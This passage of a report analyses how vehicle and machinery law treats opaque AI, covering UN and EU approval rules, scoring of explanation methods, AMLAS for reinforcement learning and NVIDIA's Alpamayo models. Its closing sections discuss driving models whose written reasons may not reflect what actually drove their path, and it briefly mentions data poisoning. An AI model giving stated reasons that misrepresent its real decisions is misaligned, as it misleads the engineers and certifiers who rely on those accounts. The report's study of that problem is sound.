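Several proposals would require more. SAE International, an engineering standards body, suggested guidance for collisions that happen during a manufacturer's road tests or an authority's own confirmatory tests. The manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause and provide an explanation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would also need evidence, before approval, that it had dealt with the causes. The UN's guidance document may be ready for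 adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have also proposed that a car promptly tell the person in the driver's seat if it cancels a handover of control, and why. Even a simple explanation, such as "You are not looking at the road", would let that person act at once.

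In October 2026, Japan asked regulators to consider end-to-end systems. It sees advantages in them, including flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps, which lowers the cost of deployment. It is concerned that their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and that root causes are hard to find after an accident. It proposes that regulators first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the rules. Japan co-chaired the group that wrote the rules, so its proposal strongly suggests that they contain no requirements for end-to-end systems yet.

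Better records would partly address the concern about reproducing decisions. But if a network carries over information from earlier images, fourteen seconds of images might not be enough to replay a crash exactly.

### The case for judging behaviour alone

There are good reasons to approve a car on evidence of its outward behaviour. That behaviour is what hurts people, and a test of the whole car covers its brakes, its sensors and the interactions between them. The harm in Tempe resulted from faulty labels combined with a one-second pause and a disabled emergency brake. Even an excellent explanation of the labelling network would not have revealed the pause or the disabled brake.

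A test can also give the right answer where an explanation gives a wrong one, for instance about whether the example car stops for a lorry at motorway speed. A regulator who relies on explanations still has to check that they are faithful, usually by running tests like this one.

Rules about behaviour also last longer. The UN instruments took roughly ten years to complete, according to Sidley. If they had required every car to produce object labels and predicted paths, they would have excluded end-to-end systems before anyone knew how safe those systems could be. Many people also seem to think in terms of behaviour. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to check that driverless cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would.

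A driving examiner who sees a learner stop for a pedestrian in a red coat can assume the learner would also stop for one in a green coat, because people's perception works in familiar ways. Nobody has the same grounds for assuming this about a network. This weakens the comparison supporters often make between approval and a driving test, in which the examiner does not inspect the learner's brain.

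It is better to limit where and when the car drives and to keep monitoring it. If a robotaxi has never been tested in snow, the company can keep it off the road when it snows. Monitoring should then reveal problems that the tests missed before the fleet grows.

As published, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, suggests an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. To be 95% confident of meeting that target, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would take 1,000 days to reach that total. No company can do that before release, so it has to rely on simulation and less direct evidence at first. Most of the direct evidence will come from this monitoring, when the cars are already carrying passengers.

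### Eriksson's reply

Eriksson (2026) objects to this in *A Laboratory on the Road*, a study of how Regulation 2022/1426, the first European framework for approving automated driving systems, deals with opacity. He starts from three forms of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described: companies keep their algorithms secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and even experts struggle to follow how machine learning works. He adds a fourth, the opacity of behaviour that emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment.

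Eriksson finds that the regulation changes vehicle approval in three ways. It restricts cars to an operational design domain. It judges a car's overall behaviour in test scenarios rather than how particular components work. It also moves much of the testing onto public roads and into the period after sale, so the boundary between testing a car and selling it disappears. He concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty. Regulators and companies keep adjusting the rules and the technology after release, and the public become subjects in an experiment.

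The description fits Waymo's school-bus repair, which did not stop the violations. Waymo's cars came under American rules, not the EU regulation, but they depended on learning after release in the same way. New human drivers also bring uncertainty onto public roads, but each makes separate mistakes, whereas Waymo's release put the same fault into a whole fleet.

Explanation would remove only part of this uncertainty. If two driverless cars meet at a narrow bridge and each follows the readable rule "wait if another car is waiting", neither will ever cross. Someone who read either controller alone could easily miss this, because the problem arises from the interaction between the cars. Eriksson's additional form of opacity is therefore a reason for realistic testing as much as for readable software.

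The other forms give regulators more reason to examine a system's internal workings. An inspector who read the design of Uber's software could have questioned its rule about tracking history and changing labels before anyone was hurt, whereas a scenario test would have exposed the rule only if the label kept changing during the test. Where a system has readable rules or intermediate results, it seems a mistake for an approval authority not to examine them. An end-to-end network may have no rule to read, so the authority would have to ask for tests with altered images instead.

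Secrecy may also get worse as car makers buy driving systems from suppliers. The UK has considered letting authorities approve such a system separately from the car. It lists benefits, such as not having to repeat assessments for different vehicles, but also warns that companies could withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

Eriksson's strongest point is that robotaxis put pedestrians at risk without their consent, whereas passengers choose to ride. Better explanations would not obtain that consent, but they could reduce the number of faults discovered only on the road.

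### "Blackbox behaviour" on the UN's list of AI risks

A separate UN working group deals with AI in vehicles generally. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, its founders wanted it because approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI for safety-critical functions. Its drafts are reference documents and do not bind manufacturers.

In April 2026, the group had a catalogue of 23 risks arranged by stage of an AI system's life, from specification to use on the road. One of them is "blackbox behaviour" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A draft from May places it among the risks of the model and its training, along with lack of robustness. Other entries include data poisoning, where someone corrupts the training data, and too little test coverage. The June version, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists seven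 risks that affect the whole system, including insufficient documentation and traceability.

For each risk, the group points to practices in existing standards, research and laws. The frameworks it names include ISO/PAS 8800 (a specification for AI in road vehicles), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, and the EU's AI Act. These are only starting points, because a manufacturer can manage the risk of a black box by documenting it, testing it more and monitoring it without making it understandable. The AI Act is also of limited help because its transparency rules apply to cars only indirectly.

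The UK suggested adding organisational risks, including a lack of independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it. This addition would be useful whatever kind of network a company builds. Engineers who trained a robotaxi may expect it to behave in a certain way, and so may not think to test whether it mistakes a mural of a street for a real one.

In October, the Netherlands proposed going further in this direction with an AI management system. Authorities would regulate AI through a company's processes for data, training, testing and changes, without needing AI test procedures for each product or having to reapprove every model update. This would save a lot of work because companies often retrain their networks, but retraining can unintentionally change behaviour. An earlier UN draft, discussed in 2023, was stricter. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it did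 not allow AI updates to significantly modify certified functions without recertification.

The stricter rule seems better for any update that affects when a car stops or gives way. An audit of Waymo's procedures might have found no problems before the release that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. Running the old and new versions through the same school-bus scenes would have been more likely to reveal the change in behavior.

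### Robots that keep learning

Robots in factories and warehouses come under the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation excludes aircraft and road vehicles that have their own approval laws. For example, it would cover a warehouse robot that carries shelves between aisles where people also walk, and that uses a neural network to determine from camera images when it must stop.

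The regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

- The robot must not act outside its defined task and the space in which it may move.
- It must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its safety software, and someone must keep each record for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the robot at any time to keep it safe.

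For control systems in general, the manufacturer must also provide a log of interventions and new safety software versions, covering five years after each upload. An investigator could use this log to establish which version was running when the robot failed to stop. But the regulation limits both kinds of record to demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured worker cannot use these provisions to demand them.

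The usefulness of the decision records will depend on what manufacturers put in them. For the warehouse robot, a minimal record would contain the camera images and the command to continue. A better one would include the network's intermediate result, "no person in aisle", so that an investigator could tell whether recognition or planning had failed. The regulation requires data on the decision-making process, which favours the fuller record, but it does not specify the contents.

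The regulation does not define "self-evolving" either. A robot that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies. A network that the manufacturer trained and then froze is harder to classify, since its behaviour no longer evolves. Excluding it would be odd, though, because a frozen network is just as hard to interpret, and the regulation's recitals mention opacity among the reasons for treating such systems as risky.

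Classification matters because manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but an independent body has to assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A manufacturer could probably avoid this by giving the safety function to something simpler, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot whenever anything comes within a metre. The network would then only choose the route. Like the shields discussed earlier, the scanner would make the network's reasons matter less, and an assessor could check the scanner much more easily than the network.

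The regulation's clearest requirement for explanation is in its section on ergonomics. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". The warehouse robot might show "Waiting: person in aisle 4" on a small screen, or turn a light towards the aisle it is about to enter. Neither UN instrument appears to include a similar general requirement for cars.

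This provision serves users well because it covers the next action as well as the reason. Like EASA's sentence on valid explanations, however, it requires the message to be comprehensible but does not specify how to check that it is true. If the robot is waiting because of a reflection in its camera image, a worker who reads "person in aisle 4" will look for someone who is not there. A manufacturer could test for this by replaying recorded stops with the person edited out.

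### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has broader requirements for high-risk AI. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these directly to an AI safety component in machinery if the law requires an independent body to assess it. The requirements would therefore cover the warehouse robot's network if it performed the safety function and counted as self-evolving.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, here the company that runs the warehouse, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances that may create risks. They must also cover any features that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not ban black-box networks that lack such features.

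Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Such oversight works for a supervisor who has seen a robot hesitate at the same corner all morning and wants to take it out of service. It offers little to a worker whom the robot will reach in half a second, so the robot's own stopping function has to protect that worker.

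Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which are in a different part of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under vehicle and aviation law. EASA made its 2025 proposal for trustworthy AI in response to this arrangement. A robotaxi company does not have to meet the requirements of Article 13 until the Commission writes similar ones into vehicle law.

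The 2024 text of the AI Act set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for its rules on high-risk AI in products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028. They also agreed to take machinery out of the Act's direct scope and let the Commission add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. Robots would then be regulated much like cars, except that the Machinery Regulation already has rules on records and on telling operators what a machine will do.

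| Law | What the manufacturer must show | What the system records | What someone must explain | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Driving at least as safe as a competent and careful human's | Safety-related driving data, including images | Why the car is safe enough, and how to read its data | Approval authority or other assessor |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safe behaviour in scenarios and on the road | Events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres | What the system does and where it may operate | Approval authority |
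| EU Machinery Regulation | That the machine stays within its task and space, and that people can correct it | Safety-related decisions and software versions | What the machine is going to do and why | Operators; authorities may request the records |
| AI Act, 2024 text | That people can interpret and oversee the system | Automatic logs of events | Capabilities, limits and how to interpret outputs | Deployer and human supervisors |

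People outside these groups get very little information. The AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but only for uses on a separate list, such as hiring and credit. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, or a visitor hit by the warehouse robot, would have to rely on investigators, regulators or a court to obtain the records.

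## Which explanations count as evidence under driving safety standards

The UN rules require a manufacturer to argue that its driverless car is safe but leave open much of what the evidence should look like, so engineers turn to industry standards for more detail. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) compare what these standards require with what six explanation methods produce. The researchers all work at NVIDIA, which supplies chips and software for self-driving cars. They argue that even a correct explanation can fail as evidence if it is the wrong type of output.

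In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck try to write explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The practitioners disagreed about what an explanation was, didn't know how to make the requirements testable, and struggled to relate them to the wording of the law.

### Four sources of requirements

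Priyadershi and colleagues work from three international standards documents and one set of guidance:

- ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a brake controller that fails because of a broken circuit or a software bug. Engineers identify dangerous situations, assess the risk of each and limit how often parts may fail.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) attributes these to "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification was inadequate or the system doesn't perform well enough. A camera system that works as designed but misses pedestrians in low sun has such an insufficiency.
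- ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. It is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024).
- AMLAS is guidance from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, from defining what the learned component must do to putting it into service, and supply a template for the safety argument at each stage.

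These documents mostly describe outcomes and let the manufacturer choose the method. For example, Hawkins and colleagues accept tests, mathematical proofs or both for verification.

### From a clause to a criterion

ISO/PAS 8800 describes an AI failure as a chain of events. For example, low sun shines into a car's camera (the triggering condition). The network was trained on few pictures of people against glare (the functional insufficiency), so it fails to detect a pedestrian (the AI error). The planning software receives no warning, and the car drives on towards the pedestrian (the hazard). Other clauses require engineers to use a safety analysis to look for such errors and insufficiencies.

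Priyadershi and colleagues make this checkable by requiring a method's output to contain "a directed causal path from input condition to hazardous behaviour". A method satisfies the criterion if its output always includes such a path, partly satisfies it if the output may include one, and fails if the output cannot. A structural causal model, which is a graph of arrows with a formula for each effect, satisfies it. A counterfactual explanation ("the car would have stopped if the sun had been higher") partly satisfies it because it covers one path at a time. SHAP fails because it produces a ranked list of inputs, which contains no causal path.

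The researchers derived 19 criteria in this way and assigned them to seven stages of a system's life. The other three criteria for identifying hazards require a method to measure the size of each effect, separate it from the influence of other factors, and list the triggering conditions.

### Why a ranking of inputs is not a cause

The missing arrows reflect a deeper limit, which Priyadershi and colleagues explain using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of question: association (what tends to occur together), intervention (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different).

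Suppose a company has records of 10,000 approaches to stopped traffic by a car whose camera sits on the roof, out of reach of the wipers. Some of the approaches ended in late braking:

| Weather | Wipers on | Wipers off |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1,800 approaches, 360 late | 200 approaches, 40 late |
| Dry | 200 approaches, 2 late | 7,800 approaches, 78 late |

Late braking was strongly associated with wiper use. The car braked late on 18.1% of approaches with the wipers on and 1.5% with them off. If an analyst trained a model to predict late braking from the wiper setting and the speed, SHAP would correctly give the wiper setting a high score, because the model would rely on it.

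An engineer who wants to fix the car has to ask what would happen under an intervention, such as never running the wipers. In the rain, the car brakes late 20% of the time whether the wipers are on or off. In the dry, it brakes late 1% of the time either way. If the wipers were off on every approach, the car would brake late 400 times in the rain and 80 times in the dry, or on 4.8% of all approaches. The rate would be the same if they were always on. Disabling the wipers would therefore not reduce late braking, because they only indicate that it is raining.

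After the car brakes late one wet evening, an investigator asks the counterfactual question of whether it would have stopped in time on a dry road. To answer it, the investigator would need the details of the car's approach that evening, and could replay the images from it through the network with the rain edited out. Averages aren't enough, because the car usually brakes in time in the rain and sometimes brakes late in the dry.

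Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, heat maps and written reasons at the level of association and argue that no improvement can move them above it. This is right for a model trained on driving records, but too strict when engineers have the driving network itself. They can then intervene on the network by changing an input and running the network again, and the marginal version of SHAP does something similar. These methods can show what changes the network's output, but not whether the records behind a wiper setting or a weather label reflect a cause on the road.

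### How the six methods scored

To compare methods, the researchers gave 2 points for satisfying a criterion, 1 for partly satisfying it and 0 for failing. For each stage they took the best score by a causal method, subtracted the best score by any other method, and divided by the maximum possible. With four criteria for hazard identification, the maximum is 8. The structural causal model scored 8, and the best alternative, counterfactual explanation, scored 3:

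(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

They call causal methods necessary at any stage where this lead is at least 30%.

| Stage | Criteria | Lead of the best causal method |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | None (tie) |
| Data management | 3 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | None (written reasons did better) |
| Verification | 2 | None (tie) |
| Monitoring in use | 3 | None (tie) |
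| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% |

Over all 19 criteria, the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing, a related method | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasons written by the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM, a kind of heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

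If the scores are right, researchers have been working on the wrong methods for three of the stages. Priyadershi and colleagues looked at two surveys of explanation methods for self-driving cars, one covering 84 papers, and found no structural causal models in either survey at any stage.

### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

A high score means only that a method produces the right type of output. A causal model with every arrow in the wrong place would still satisfy the first criterion. To see what the methods produce in practice, the researchers tried three of them on an NVIDIA system that uses camera images to plan a path and writes a short reason for it.

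They used 1,996 clips of real driving and seven disturbances: extra brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor. They applied these at several strengths to make 39 altered versions of each clip, which gave 79,840 cases including the originals. They measured how far the planned path moved, and repeated the analysis with ten different splits of the clips into training and test sets.

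As expected, SHAP produced a ranked list of inputs. It explained a separate statistical model that predicted how far the path would move, and that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation, which limited what SHAP could show. The top input was a general measure of disturbance strength. In silent failures, the path moved by more than a metre but the written reason stayed the same. SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five inputs in 52.9% of the silent failures the researchers examined.

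The causal model did worse than you would expect from its score. A program learned the model's graph from the data by testing which quantities remain related after controlling for the others. Brightness, darkness and noise had a path to the outcome in all ten runs. Fog, motion blur, rain and the blocked sensor never had one at the researchers' strict significance level of 0.01. A path from fog appeared when they relaxed the level to 0.05, but the other three had none even at 0.10.

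Those three disturbances do affect the planned path, so an engineer who trusted the graph would have wrongly concluded that rain had no effect on the path. When the researchers compared the altered clips directly with the originals, they found an effect for all seven disturbances. They attribute the missing arrows to the statistical test, which had difficulty detecting the three because their effects were smaller and each appeared in less than a tenth of the cases.

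The simple comparison is interventional evidence, although Priyadershi and colleagues class it as correlational evidence that can serve as a "proxy" when a causal model is weak. They added rain to the clips and left everything else in the scene unchanged, so the rain caused the difference in the path. This is enough to answer Pearl's second question without a learned graph, but it doesn't show that the artificial rain resembles real rain. The rubric has no column for this kind of experiment, although the comparison gave the most complete results in the pilot.

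In one silent failure, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal when extra brightness moved its path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth in importance. The causal model had access to a label naming the disturbance, but the abnormality it detected from the data was a symptom further down the causal chain. The written reason didn't change either, but the researchers had selected the case because of that. Across all cases where the path moved a lot, some part of the written reason changed 48.4% of the time.

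The result for diagnosis is more damaging. The researchers tested whether a learned model could identify the disturbance from its effects alone, much as a crash investigator would have to. It was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common answer (30.8%). Incident investigation is one of the three stages where causal methods are supposed to be necessary, but on this evidence they are not yet useful there.

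The researchers acknowledge these limits. They describe the match between predicted and observed output types as a sanity check, which is fair because a program's design determines its output type. They tested one driving system on one dataset and scored the other three methods without running them.

### What the standards mean by "causal"

The necessity verdicts depend on how Priyadershi and colleagues interpret "causal". Where a standard calls for causal evidence, they take it to mean evidence about interventions and counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. They acknowledge that the word can also mean a well-reasoned engineering account of how one event leads to another, and that other readings would favour causal methods less.

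The weaker reading seems at least as natural. ISO describes the causal model in ISO/PAS 8800 as a conceptual model for reasoning about errors and their causes, which an engineer could draw on a whiteboard. Priyadershi and colleagues point out that the document includes causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques, but listing a technique doesn't make it compulsory. ISO also says that AI applications vary too widely for detailed requirements, and it leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. Three of the four criteria for hazard identification nevertheless cite ISO/PAS 8800. The cited clauses cover the safety analysis of AI systems, so the requirement may be real but apply at a different stage from hazard identification.

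Richard Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, sits on the British committee that mirrors the one responsible for ISO/PAS 8800, so his example suggests how an insider reads the document. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), the learned component must detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to look for gaps in their data and the root causes of those gaps. In the example, the developers count the images for each level of rain, fog and glare, find too few with heavy rain, and add synthetic ones. They found this gap by counting, although data management is another stage where causal methods are supposed to be necessary. The example doesn't cover every requirement, but it shows that a developer can make progress without a causal model.

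A safety case also combines evidence from many sources, whereas the rubric scores each method alone. Engineers could draw the low-sun chain by hand and then support each arrow separately. A count of the training images would support the claim that few of them show people against glare. Tests with edited images would show whether glare makes the network miss people, and a simulation would show what the planning software does next. Engineers might have first identified glare as a possible cause using SHAP or a heat map. Together these methods would provide a directed chain, though none does alone.

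Another problem is that the researchers did the scoring themselves. They checked that all three verdicts hold if any single score changes by one step, but two changes could overturn a verdict. They describe five of the eleven criteria at the three stages as their own formalisations of what the clauses imply, including two of the three for data management. If another rater decided that the structural causal model only partly satisfied those two, its lead would fall from 50% to 17%, well below the threshold. Priyadershi and colleagues plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring blind, and promise to downgrade any verdict that the raters dispute.

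The case for hazard identification is stronger, because overturning it would take at least three such changes. The general warning also holds under either reading of "causal". A manufacturer who submits a ranked list as a hazard analysis has not done the analysis.

### What certification experts expect from explanations

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Eight expected explanations to have a medium impact as certification evidence, six expected less, and one expected more. Those in favour thought explanations could supply a small piece of the evidence, alongside testing and formal proof. The researchers recruited the experts from their own contacts, so the proportions may not hold more widely.

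The experts were more positive about using explanations during development. Several had used them to find errors or bias in a model, or to understand their data better. Two reported failures when explanation methods were applied to time series, the form in which a controller receives most of its sensor readings. One of them found that the methods missed patterns in the frequencies of a signal, much as the SHAP analysis at Delft missed a frequency in the elevator's movement.

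Two experts raised an objection that applies to the NVIDIA rubric. Certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence has the form the standard requires, and assume that the evidence is correct. This usually works for a brake test, but an honest manufacturer who uses an explanation method can unknowingly submit false evidence. Either the manufacturer must guarantee that the explanation is faithful, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier must examine how the manufacturer produced it, which takes expertise that many certifiers lack.

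Checking the type of output fits the traditional approach and has the same weakness. The causal graph from the pilot would pass the first criterion even with rain missing from it. To catch the error, a certifier would have to ask for the comparison of altered and original clips, which would be better evidence than the graph.

Fresz and colleagues also report that ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a learned system bases its decisions on relevant data rather than on artefacts. They add that manufacturers can make this analysis a pass-or-fail test. SHAP and heat maps are better suited to it than to tracing a hazard, provided someone confirms the result by changing the input. Even under the NVIDIA scoring, SHAP is admissible for safety requirements and verification, and Grad-CAM for verification.

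### Assuring a reinforcement-learning controller without explaining it

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapt it to controllers that learn by trial and error in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). Such a controller has no fixed dataset to inspect, so they replace the datasets with separate plans for training, the developers' own tests, and verification by an independent team. The developers are not allowed to see the verification plan while they build the controller. The requirements describe whole trips because a single action is rarely safe or unsafe in itself.

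The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. The developers' 1,000 test trips indicated that it met its requirements. The verification team then ran 500 trips from random positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trips to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle's behaviour and checked that model mathematically.

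| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of trips | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Collides in no more than 10% of trips | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to revise the plans. The failure on unsafe zones is clear, but the other is uncertain because 57.6% is too close to 60% with only 250 trips. The results for random starts are also less reassuring than they look, because an average of 15.5 steps doesn't show that every trip stayed below 20.

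The verification team found the weakness by testing the vehicle in a difficult situation they had chosen, without anyone explaining the network. The result is good evidence that the vehicle isn't ready, but it doesn't show the developers what to change. One possible cause is the reward, which penalises a collision 100 times as heavily as a step in an unsafe zone, so the vehicle may cut through the zones to get away from the obstacle. The developers could raise the smaller penalty, retrain the vehicle and repeat the 250 trips. That would also be an intervention, and it wouldn't require SHAP or a causal graph.

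Someone also has to read the specification carefully. As printed, the reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. The requirements for the mathematical check swap the codes for collision and arrival, so they call for at least a 60% chance of collision. The results suggest that both are misprints. If the software had contained these errors, an explanation of the trained network might have revealed that the vehicle had learned to hit obstacles, but someone checking the specification by hand would have found the cause sooner.

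### The standards are changing

ISO decided in February 2026 to revise ISO/PAS 8800, and it lists ISO 21448 for revision. It registered the first parts of a new ISO 8800 series on 7 October. ISO intends Part 1 to define the vocabulary and concepts for the series, and Part 2 to set general requirements for AI safety.

Part 1 would be the natural place to define what a cause-and-effect chain must contain. If ISO adopts Pearl's meaning, manufacturers will need evidence from interventions, which they should be able to supply with controlled tests as well as causal models. If ISO keeps the looser engineering meaning, a chain drawn by hand could be enough, and certifiers would have to ask what evidence supports each arrow.

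## Driving models that state their reasons

One of the six methods in the NVIDIA comparison was a short reason written by the driving model itself. It scored only moderately as evidence, but people want reasons like "Stop because a van is blocking the lane" because they read like a cause-and-effect chain that a developer, a certifier and a passenger can all follow. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write sentences of this kind, while a planner from the robotaxi company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) makes its decisions through named concepts. A sensible reason may have played no part in the decision, and the two designs handle this problem very differently.

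### How Alpamayo plans a path

Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models, which take camera images, can produce text, and output movements. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the original version, which has two parts. A language model receives recent images from several cameras and a record of the car's motion, and writes a short account of the driving decision and its causes. NVIDIA calls this a Chain of Causation. A second network, the action expert, then plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

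The path consists of an acceleration and a curvature (how tightly the car turns) for each tenth of a second. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s, and a delivery van has stopped in its lane 40 metres ahead with a traffic cone beside it. If the action expert outputs an acceleration of −2 m/s² and zero curvature at every step, the car travels 36 metres and stops after six seconds.

The action expert arrives at these numbers by starting with random ones and refining them, a technique called flow matching. In training, the software mixes random noise ε with the recorded driver's controls *a*:

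*z* = (1 − *t*) ε + *t a*

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the driver's recorded controls). The action expert receives the mixture *z* and learns to predict *a* − ε, the direction from the noise to those controls. If the driver braked at −2.0 m/s² and the noise is 0.8, the mixture at *t* = 0.5 is −0.6 and the direction is −2.8. On a new road there is no recording, so the action expert starts from noise and repeatedly moves in the direction it predicts, for instance in ten steps of −0.28 from 0.8 to −2.0. Different starting noise can produce a different path, such as one that goes around the van.

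While planning a path, the action expert can read the language model's internal values for the whole sequence. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), this includes the images, the motion history, the prompt and the written account. The account is a small part of the sequence. A short one takes 7 to 30 tokens (the units in which the model processes images and text), while four cameras with four frames each take 2,560 at an image size that NVIDIA gives as an example. Token counts don't measure influence, but the action expert clearly has enough information to plan a path without using the account.

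### How NVIDIA made the training accounts

NVIDIA found that existing collections of driving explanations were often vague ("be cautious"), cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, or referred to events that had not happened yet. It therefore set up a stricter procedure:

1. Select video clips that contain a clear driving decision.
2. Mark the moment of the decision, so that nobody can cite a later event as a cause.
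3. List only the things visible before that moment that influenced the decision.
4. Choose the decision from a fixed list, with at most one of seven options for speed and one of eight for steering.
5. Combine the decision and its causes into a sentence.

People label some of the clips and software labels the rest. The resulting accounts are clear, but each is an observer's opinion of why the recorded driver acted that way. Alpamayo learns to write what an annotator would write about the scene, which may not match what determines its own path.

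NVIDIA then applies reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good reasoning, as judged by another large model, and for agreement between the account and the path. The reward is lower if the account describes stopping for the van but the path continues past it. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, this stage improved reasoning quality by 45% and agreement by 37%.

A driving model's stated reasons should agree with the path it takes, because an account that contradicts the path cannot explain it. But training can increase agreement by changing either one to fit the other. A passenger who describes each turn as the driver makes it will also agree with the driver nearly all the time, without steering the car. High agreement therefore does not show that the model's stated reasons influenced its path.

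Some designs deliberately compute the action before the reason. In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) propose a network that scores four possible actions and feeds those scores into a component that selects from 21 reasons. They argue that a component has to know the decision before it can explain it. Their new measure, the Joint F1 score, gives credit only when the action and the reason are both correct, and recognises 33 sensible pairs. This is a stricter test of correctness than scoring the two separately, but it doesn't test faithfulness, since a reason can score well even though, in this network, it can never have produced the action.

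### From Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 2 Super

*Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path. In simulated driving, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) gives 35% as the reduction in close encounters, so NVIDIA has either revised the results or mixed them up. NVIDIA also used the model to drive a real car in a city, with a delay of 99 milliseconds.

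The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out on 4 August 2026. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) puts its training data at roughly 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million written accounts. The published results for the three generations are:

| | Alpamayo 1 (formerly R1) | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 10 billion | 34 billion |
| Path error, best of six attempts | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
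| Reasoning score | – | 0.414 | 0.433 |
| Simulated driving score | 0.73 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The path error is calculated only for the proposed path, out of six, that is closest to the one the human driver took. More than tripling the number of weights reduced this error by 5 millimetres. The margins on the last two driving scores also overlap, so the newest model is not clearly a better driver than its predecessor. It does more, however, because it covers all sides of the car and can draw boxes around the objects it refers to.

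On the reasoning test, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, higher than either Alpamayo model. NVIDIA lists no driving result for GPT-5.5. A model can therefore score well on reasoning by writing good explanations of driving scenes, whether or not those explanations have any connection with how a car is controlled.

NVIDIA intends Alpamayo mainly for data centres. A car maker would train a smaller network, the student, to copy it, and install the student in the car. If the student brakes for no obvious reason, an engineer can run the recording through Alpamayo and read the explanation it generates. Because a different network produced it, this would be a post hoc explanation of the student's braking even if it described Alpamayo's own decision perfectly.

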